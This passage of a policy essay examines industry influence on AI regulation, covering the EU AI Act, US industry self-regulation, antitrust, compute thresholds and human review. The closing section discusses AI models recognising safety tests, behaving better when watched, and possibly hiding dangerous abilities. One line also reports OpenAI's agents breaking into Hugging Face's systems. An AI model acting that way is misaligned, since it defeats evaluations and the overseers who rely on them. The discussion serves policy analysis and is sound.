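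The evidence for that conclusion includes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess to those they should consider. This made the Code less demanding, as Meta and other companies generally wanted, but it does not establish that anyone asked for this particular change. The drafters also had a legal reason for it, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and simpler systems can discriminate too.

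The Code went further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories must normally let independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Microsoft signed the Code, although in 2023 it had asked legislators to remove references to independent experts.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed the Code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal suggests that the Code places some burden on its signatories. The other companies' signatures are harder to interpret, because some may already have been doing what the Code requires.

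### Standards and the Digital Omnibus

The requirements for high-risk systems depend on technical standards, which private European standards organisations write. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard, so the people who write the standard decide much of what the law requires. An anonymous participant told the Observatory that large companies can afford staff for this work while most campaign groups cannot. The participant added that a company may have one employee on a committee and also pay "six or seven consultants". The consultants do not have to name their clients. This is one person's account, but it describes an advantage that money would likely bring.

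The standards were late, and in July 2025 about 45 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to postpone the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) matched the proposals, article by article, to requests from large technology companies.

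The AI part became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk requirements would have begun to apply. It postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for systems built into products, but did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
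|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; generators already on the market must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
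| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems built into products |

Some of the changes go against the developers' interests. When another company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help that company comply. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes information about known failures and access for testing, and it allows fines for providers that refuse. This partly addresses the old complaint that developers push their duties onto customers. But a provider can still avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

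The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice. Such approval could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The change makes the Code less likely to bind companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, and newcomers, who had less say in writing it.

The delay may favour incumbents in another way. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the requirements, while a newcomer with a similar product has to meet them. American airlines that were already flying in 1938 got a similar advantage from their certificates. The advantage in Europe is much smaller, because a company loses the exemption when it significantly changes the system's design, and AI products change often.

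The changes also disappointed people who wanted a lighter Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only gained time.

### Did the companies capture the Act?

Carpenter and Moss's test first requires an account of the public interest that critics can challenge. One candidate is that whoever can reduce a serious risk most cheaply should have to do so. On that view, developers should test for flaws that every product built on a model would inherit, and their customers should test for dangers specific to a particular use. The 2021 proposal failed this standard before most of the recorded lobbying over models, probably because the Commission had not foreseen how widely companies would use one model for many purposes. Classifying every system like ChatGPT as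 high-risk would also have failed it, by imposing strict requirements on harmless uses. So OpenAI's success in avoiding that classification is weak evidence of capture, even though the company asked in writing to avoid it.

The change between June and December 2023 comes closer to regulatory capture. Developers of smaller models no longer had to assess risks that they could often find more cheaply than their customers could. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had asked for lighter rules and had access to ministers, and their governments adopted their position within months. It is less clear how much of the change the two companies caused, because France and Germany wanted national AI companies for their own reasons. Fortune (2023) pointed to the German government's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha, in which SAP and Bosch had invested. In April 2023, an internal memo at the German economy ministry had already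 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI.

Industrial policy is not capture if officials choose it because they think it will benefit the public. But here officials seem to have relied heavily on two companies for their view of what the industry needed, while thousands of smaller firms wanted something else. However, elected governments made the decision openly, and Carpenter and Moss are more cautious about calling that capture. The evidence fits corrosive capture better than any other kind, but it does not prove that the companies' lobbying, rather than the governments' own ambitions, changed the text.

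Legal uncertainty is a good explanation for much of the Omnibus. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the high-risk requirements meant, and the Omnibus cites the late standards as a reason for the delay. Evidence that companies had deliberately slowed the standards would strengthen the case for capture. Companies also failed to get the pause they wanted on the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers.

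If this was capture, it was weak capture, because the public is still better off with the Act than without it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their precautions. A law with only voluntary codes, as the three governments had proposed, would have given the Commission much less power to demand answers.

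The companies may gain more from weak enforcement than they did from the drafting. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Campaigners and researchers warned in an open letter (summarised by Uuk) that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computation and test results.

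## Safety standards written by the companies

Companies lobbied over the wording of the EU's AI Act, but in the United States they have written much of the frontier safety standards themselves. By early December 2026, six of them had signed a one-page agreement with the White House, and three were planning a self-regulatory body, an industry-run or industry-funded organisation that sets standards for its members.

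### From a proposed regulator to a private one

The plan for a standards body began with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 14 July he proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Hassabis preferred this model to a new federal agency.

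SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in early August the White House invited companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review its draft framework for testing models before release. American agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule and let anyone comment. This requirement doesn't apply to voluntary frameworks, so officials could show the draft only to the companies whose models they would test.

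The White House also drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. Industry would have run the regulator under either design being considered, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. Even so, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected when President Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August. He argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report.

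The order then stalled, for reasons that are disputed. Li, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports only that the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since the two men's opposition may have influenced officials. Li reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

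OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All further details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The working group has not decided who may join or whether SAFA would test models itself.

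The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about running SAFA. Li also lists possible scientific advisers with a background in safety research, including Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, although Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to adopt internal safety controls, give its staff enough authority to oversee them, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the results. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon were at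 the White House that day, but their companies did not sign. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg had proposed the agreement and circulated the draft, and Huang had gathered support for it. Gold (2026) first reported Zuckerberg's role in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*.

The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies accepted some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and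 it will aim to hold a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework | Reportedly finished, mostly unpublished | Voluntary on paper, though officials have used export controls and informal pressure |
| Order for a public-private regulator | Stalled in draft | Nobody |
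| SAFA | OpenAI has confirmed work on a standards body; the details are only reported | Powers not set out |
| Joint Commitment | Signed by six companies and the president | Nobody directly |
| Deadlines of 3 December | Agreed, and published by the White House | Nobody directly |

### When a voluntary promise has legal force

Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no penalties for breaking it. A company that broke its promises could still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in a share offering. California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer wrote its new auditor into that framework, California could enforce what had been a voluntary promise.

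The greater weakness is that the companies promised little. They must hire an auditor, but the agreement has no detailed standard for what the auditor should examine, so a company could keep every promise with a superficial audit. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the signatories already take some of the steps or had already promised to.

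The agreement states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", so whoever drafts a voluntary standard may also be drafting the starting point for a statute. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

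### How a standards body could shut out rivals

Companies can use a private safety standard to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, wanted the National Electrical Code to approve their product. A private association writes the code, and many American states and cities adopt it as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a steel maker could be liable under antitrust law for packing the meeting.

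SAFA's founders would not need to recruit anyone, because they are the only member companies so far. The risk of capture depends heavily on whether later members get an equal vote. It also depends on the definition of a frontier model, because SAFA would decide which models need an evaluation. A narrow definition would exempt most newcomers, but the founders could also choose one that included a rival's next model and excluded some of their own.

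The cost of testing could favour the founders even if every company faced the same tests. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent $20 million developing tests for their own use, and SAFA then adopted those tests. A challenger would have to build or buy the testing capacity that the founders had already paid for.

Control over auditors could create a queue for audits. Suppose SAFA accredited five audit firms that could each examine four models a year, and the three founders booked 15 of the 20 audits in advance. Ten challengers with one model each would then compete for the remaining five, and half would have to wait until the following year. SAFA has no power to stop them from releasing their models, but they might lose customers who insist on an audited product. The problem would be worse if a state accepted only auditors accredited by SAFA for a compulsory audit such as the one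 Illinois will require from 2028.

Accreditation also has a legitimate purpose, since without it a developer could hire an auditor who knew nothing about AI. A qualification open to any competent firm would give customers better information without limiting the number of auditors.

### How it could hold standards down

Companies that write their own standard may also agree on an easy one. Suppose three developers test new models for six, four and two weeks before release. If all three must agree on the standard, it will probably be two weeks, because the company that tests for two weeks can refuse anything longer. An auditor would then certify all three, and the company that tests for six weeks may cut back, since customers and officials will regard two weeks as enough.

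The same developers might all prefer six weeks of testing, though, if each could be sure that the others would wait too. A company that tests for longer on its own may lose business to a faster rival. A common standard removes that risk if somebody checks that companies follow it. This is the best argument for letting competitors agree on safety measures. Without enforcement, such an agreement may achieve little, because the first company to break it gains the most.

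Developers choose and pay their own auditors, and under SAFA an organisation set up by the largest developers would also decide whether those auditors were qualified. An auditor that gave one of these developers a bad report would risk losing both the client and its accreditation. A public agency could reduce this risk by assigning auditors or accrediting them itself.

A voluntary standard can also weaken regulation by making a law seem unnecessary. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the Joint Commitment "a start", which leaves room for further measures. But the evidence that the commitment has displaced a stronger measure is mixed. Trump opposed federal legislation before he signed the commitment, and members of Congress have kept proposing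 bills since.

### Meta, Nvidia and open-weight developers

The industry was divided over who should oversee it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, then turned to a private one. Meta and Nvidia resisted a new regulator and then led the work on the Joint Commitment, which leaves each company in charge of its own controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Nvidia sells chips to developers, so it would lose sales if a regulator slowed them down. Meta also had reason to distrust a body designed by three of its competitors.

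This sequence comes close to corrosive capture. A plan for a regulator stalled after two executives opposed it, and one of them then drafted a weaker agreement that the president signed. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires that industry pressure caused the change and that the public lost by it. Whether the pressure caused the change depends on which account of the stalled order is right. Trump may have needed little persuasion, since he promised on the day of the signing not to stifle AI. Whether the public lost is uncertain because industry would have run the proposed regulator anyway.

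Developers of open-weight models are in a different position from Meta. Li reports that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face SAFA's first evaluations, but could later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that open-weight developers will find it hard to take part in writing the standards. An exemption now would help these developers less if the founders settled the rules before the developers' models came within scope. They would gain more from a vote at the beginning, even while exempt.

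### The antitrust dispute

Competitors that write rules together may break antitrust law. Dario Amodei asked the federal government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

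To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies had made an agreement. Several executives can each say that the industry should slow down without having agreed with one another to do it. The lawsuit still helps explain why Amodei wanted legal protection before holding private talks about a slowdown.

Whether the companies need a waiver depends on what they want to do. Telling a competitor about a security flaw is rarely an antitrust problem. Courts normally judge a shared technical standard by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement to delay training new models is much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to produce less, which is usually illegal whatever the reason. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding among its members would endanger the public.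 SAFA could therefore probably write tests under existing law, but a joint slowdown might need a waiver or a government order.

The truckers' exemption for setting rates together showed that a waiver has its own dangers. A waiver for AI could exclude prices, customers and wages and require an official to attend the talks, but companies that discuss when to release their models are already discussing something close to output. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks the government did not intend to challenge, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue.

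Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, rejects special treatment for the industry. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she groups the request for antitrust immunity with two other demands she attributes to AI companies: a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that would override state laws. She argues that all three would free the industry from law that already applies to everyone else, and adds that "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones". In her view, companies can share safety information without colluding, and letting them collude would create a cartel protected from the usual pressure of lawsuits.

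Teachout would rely more on liability for harm, consumer protection and criminal law, enforced by state attorneys general and private plaintiffs as well as federal agencies. An industry that captured one agency would still face the other enforcers. Liability can also work before any harm occurs, because investors avoid companies that may have to pay enormous damages. Her examples include cars, which became safer under the threat of lawsuits, and drugs, where lawsuits forced companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also wants new safety laws added to the existing ones, whereas Dickinson would keep new statutes rare.

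Teachout's point about dispersed enforcement is a good reply to the fear that early rules will be captured, since a company would have to influence many courts and state officials at once. It is less convincing for the largest risks. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the company no more than if the damage were a tenth as large. The nuclear industry also shows that companies facing large liabilities may persuade Congress to cap them. Rejecting a private cartel also does not rule out a specialised public agency, which could supply evidence for the lawsuits Teachout wants to encourage.

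### How self-regulation worked for brokers

FINRA has powers that SAFA would lack. Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, and it can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The SEC has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Federal law also forbids it to restrict competition unnecessarily. Like FINRA, SAFA would be a private body that sets standards for its industry, but the reported plan doesn't include comparable government oversight or legal limits.

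Self-regulation among brokers has failed badly at times, even with a public supervisor. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), oversaw the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers there earned the spread, the difference between the prices at which they bought and sold a share. In a 1994 paper, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks at a time when prices moved in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. A spread of 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents earned the dealer an extra $125 on 1,000 shares.

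The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in 1996. The same year, the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the market. It also required the NASD to give the public more say in its governance and to apply uniform standards to firms that wanted to join. Outside researchers had found the pattern, and public agencies stopped it. If the NASD had been the only authority, investors might have kept paying too much.

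FINRA's record on individual brokers is mixed as well. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used its public database to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of the advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another in the industry within a year. Outsiders could measure the problem only because FINRA's data was public, which is a reason to make self-regulatory bodies publish what they know. The figures do not show what would have happened under a government regulator.

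### How it worked for nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging case. American utilities founded it in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees described how it worked in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO sent teams of experts, some borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant and grade it. Its president then presented the grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of his peers. The other executives had reason to care, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed their plants.

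Safety improved over the following years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The NRC had also tightened its own rules after the accident, so the improvement was not due to INPO alone.

Peer pressure alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. For several years INPO criticised how the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, ran it, but the company did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and senior executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC, because a utility that ignored its peers knew that a public regulator could close its plant.

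The chemical industry's main American trade association launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care in 1989, with codes of conduct but at first no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in a 2000 study that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies with poor records may have joined for appearances, knowing that nobody would expel them.

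As with the utilities, the public may blame all AI developers for one company's accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the whole industry came under pressure. But most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so each has more reason to hide its problems from the others and more to gain from a standard that a rival cannot meet.

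## Rules that fix an immature technical design

Even without pressure from industry, legislators may write the current best technical method into law and leave it there after engineers find a better one.

### How a method gets stuck

Suppose a law passed in 2026 requires every frontier developer to run a particular safety test. Each developer spends $10 million on staff and software for it, and a few firms specialise in supplying it. In 2028 researchers show that the test misses a serious danger and propose a new one. A developer that switches to the new test breaks the law, and one that runs both has to pay for both. A developer that runs only the old test has a good defence in court, even if its own engineers no longer trust the results. Most developers will therefore keep the old test, and its suppliers will lobby to preserve the requirement. The lobbying might amount to capture, but the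 old test would become entrenched even without it, as happened with light-water reactors when American nuclear rules developed around them.

A performance standard avoids much of this. In a building code, a design standard might require fire doors to be five centimetres of solid oak, while a performance standard might require them to hold back a fire for 30 minutes. The 30-minute rule lets a manufacturer use steel, or a material that did not exist when officials wrote the code.

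The 30-minute rule works because a laboratory can put a door in a furnace and time it. Without a reliable measurement, a regulator cannot tell who has complied, and companies can aim for a good score instead of a safe product. AI has no equivalent test. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no scale on which each extra unit means the same improvement in a model, the way each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in heat. A rule that limited each new model to being 10 per cent more capable than the last would therefore have no definite meaning.

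### Utah's digital signatures

According to Biddle's *Misplaced Priorities*, Utah enacted a law on 9 March 1995 to make electronic signatures as binding as ink ones. The law relied on public-key cryptography, in which the signer keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key produced the signature. But a stranger cannot tell whose key it is. Utah therefore planned for "certification authorities", businesses that would check people's identities and issue certificates linking them to their keys.

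Utah's law was the first comprehensive one of its kind, and half a dozen governments asked the state about it, according to the Deseret News article *Utah law making digital waves around world*. One supporter told Government Technology that national banks would certify large transactions and a local body shop might certify small ones. Minnesota passed a similar law in 1997.

Critics complained that Utah had chosen a technology too soon. The original Act endorsed the X.509 certificate format, and FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* records the objection that such laws would discourage later inventions. A few companies also owned patents that public-key cryptography depended on, so the law favoured them whether or not they had asked for it.

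Most people ended up signing electronic documents in simpler ways, such as typing a name or clicking a button. In 2000 Congress gave legal force to almost any electronic sound or symbol used as a signature. "It can be pressing the number nine on my phone," an executive at a Utah certification company told BizWest (2000). Utah repealed its own law in March 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*.

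Utah's legislators backed a design that the public did not want, and the law remained in force for eleven years. It did little visible harm because nobody had to use the design and other kinds of signature remained legal. A bad choice of design would have done much more harm if the law had made its use compulsory.

### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s most American drivers did not wear seat belts, and many got around the warning buzzers by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them. The federal road safety agency responded by requiring an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting unless the driver sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. The requirement took effect on 15 August 1973 for 1974 model-year cars, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004).

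The rule left carmakers a choice of design. LSU Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) notes that they could install automatic protection but chose interlocks. Interlocks were cheaper, and Ford executives had urged President Nixon in 1971 to hold back an airbag requirement. Carmakers also had little time to refine the interlock. A writer for The Detroit Bureau, who thought it a good idea before its time, says they had six months' notice.

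The interlock did make people buckle up. In roadside counts published in 1975, the researcher Leon Robertson found belt use about twice as high in the new cars as in the previous year's models. But drivers hated it, and in October 1974, after 14 months, Congress banned the agency from requiring it.

Congress repealed the rule and also prohibited any safety standard that would "require or allow" an interlock as a way to comply. It limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds as well (GPO, 2009). The buzzer limit lasted until 2012, and regulators still may not require an interlock. The original rule was easy to undo, but the reaction to it kept better versions of the same idea out of federal standards for decades. An AI safeguard that annoys millions of users could provoke a similar ban.

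### Emission limits without a named technology

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required emission cuts that no car could yet achieve. New cars had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976, compared with 1970 levels. The Act did not prescribe a technology (Equitable Growth, 2016), so companies could develop or license whatever worked.

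Carmakers said the limits were technically impossible, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. A General Motors vice president warned Congress of a possible "complete stoppage of the entire production", as quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. Carmakers had some reason to complain about the deadlines, which the government postponed several times, and Congress later relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit. But the industry had also been slow to try. The engineer Eugène Houdry had built a basic catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gas, by the late 1950s. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the government accused carmakers of conspiring for years to keep such devices off the market.

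Most American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and by 1981 a better type also broke down nitrogen oxides. Today's cars are 99 per cent cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

The open wording also helped a newcomer. Honda, which then sold very few cars in the United States, met the 1975 limits with an engine that needed no catalytic converter. A law that prescribed converters would have made Honda fit one anyway, eliminating its advantage. So a performance standard can reduce the risk of creating an entry barrier as well as the risk of freezing a design.

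All this depended on a test in which officials ran each type of car on rollers through a fixed driving cycle and weighed the pollutants it produced per mile. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected this cycle and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

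### Compute thresholds

Most frontier AI laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for how dangerous the model may be. The number is easy to state, and a developer can estimate it in advance. But like a named technology, this measure can go out of date.

The clearest evidence of this came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of them were among the most capable models in the world when they were released. The count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

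California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has trained one such model, it remains a frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but the law does not require transparency reports for most of its 2026 releases. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. A less careful company with equally efficient methods could publish no such reports, and if all its models were below the threshold, the law would not cover it at all.

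The gap is likely to widen. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, in about two years developers could use 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, to match a model trained with 10^26. At the fastest rate, they could do so in less than seven months.

Developers can also move computation from training to use. A model that reasons longer about each question, or tries many answers and picks the best, can match a model trained with far more computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts. None of the laws it reviews attaches a duty to this later computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that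 fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests scoring a model by adding the weighted logarithms of the computation used to train it and the computation used to run it. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^14 on an answer scores 26 + 14 = 40, as does a model trained with 10^25 that uses 10^15. The score captures the trade-off between training and use, but customers decide how long a model reasons, so a developer would not know its score before release. Under SB 53, officials who review the law's definitions should favour ones that a developer can apply in advance and an outsider can check (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

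OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, which trains them to solve scientific problems and write code. A law that fixed a loss figure today could therefore become as outdated as one that fixed a number of computing operations.

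Computation can still serve as a first filter, as *Beyond Training* recommends. A more adaptable law would presume that models above the threshold are covered and let a regulator add a model below it on stated grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The EU's AI Act already does this. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly (2025), and left only the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027. Opposition to the bill thus made the law harder to update, although giving officials more discretion would also have had risks.

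### Mandatory human review

Many laws require a person to check an automated system's decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed this until December 2027 at the earliest. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. He also argued that the requirement can make matters worse, because officials feel safer adopting a faulty system if a person signs off on its decisions.

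Later experiments support him on the first point. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Many followed the wrong suggestions even though they could see the images themselves.

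In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The combination tended to help where the person was better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. A law that requires a person to review every decision may therefore improve accuracy when it passes but reduce accuracy years later, once the AI has become better than the reviewer.

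Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer corrects 20 of them but also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 mistakes and raises the total to 278. Review also takes time. If an AI agent performs 5,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing one day's actions takes almost 42 hours.

Human review has purposes besides accuracy. A person can answer for a decision, hear an appeal, or notice that a system is behaving in a way its designers did not foresee, and most of the experiments did not test for these benefits. But a law could require proof that the review works. For example, it could require an agency to insert known errors into the reviewers' work, publish the share they catch, and use another safeguard if that share is too low. Software could then do part of the checking without a change in the law. Green similarly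 proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their oversight is effective before they use an algorithm.

### Safety tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test, but AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

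Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that it does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In early 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 and saw so many signs of recognition that it doubted more tests of the same kind would reveal much about the model's intentions. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, an outside review, supported the decision to release the model but described Anthropic's process for making such decisions as "breaking down".

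This affects some tests more than others. A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A good result on a test of honesty or obedience is much weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well only because it knows it is being tested. A model might also hide a dangerous ability, which would make even tests of ability unreliable.

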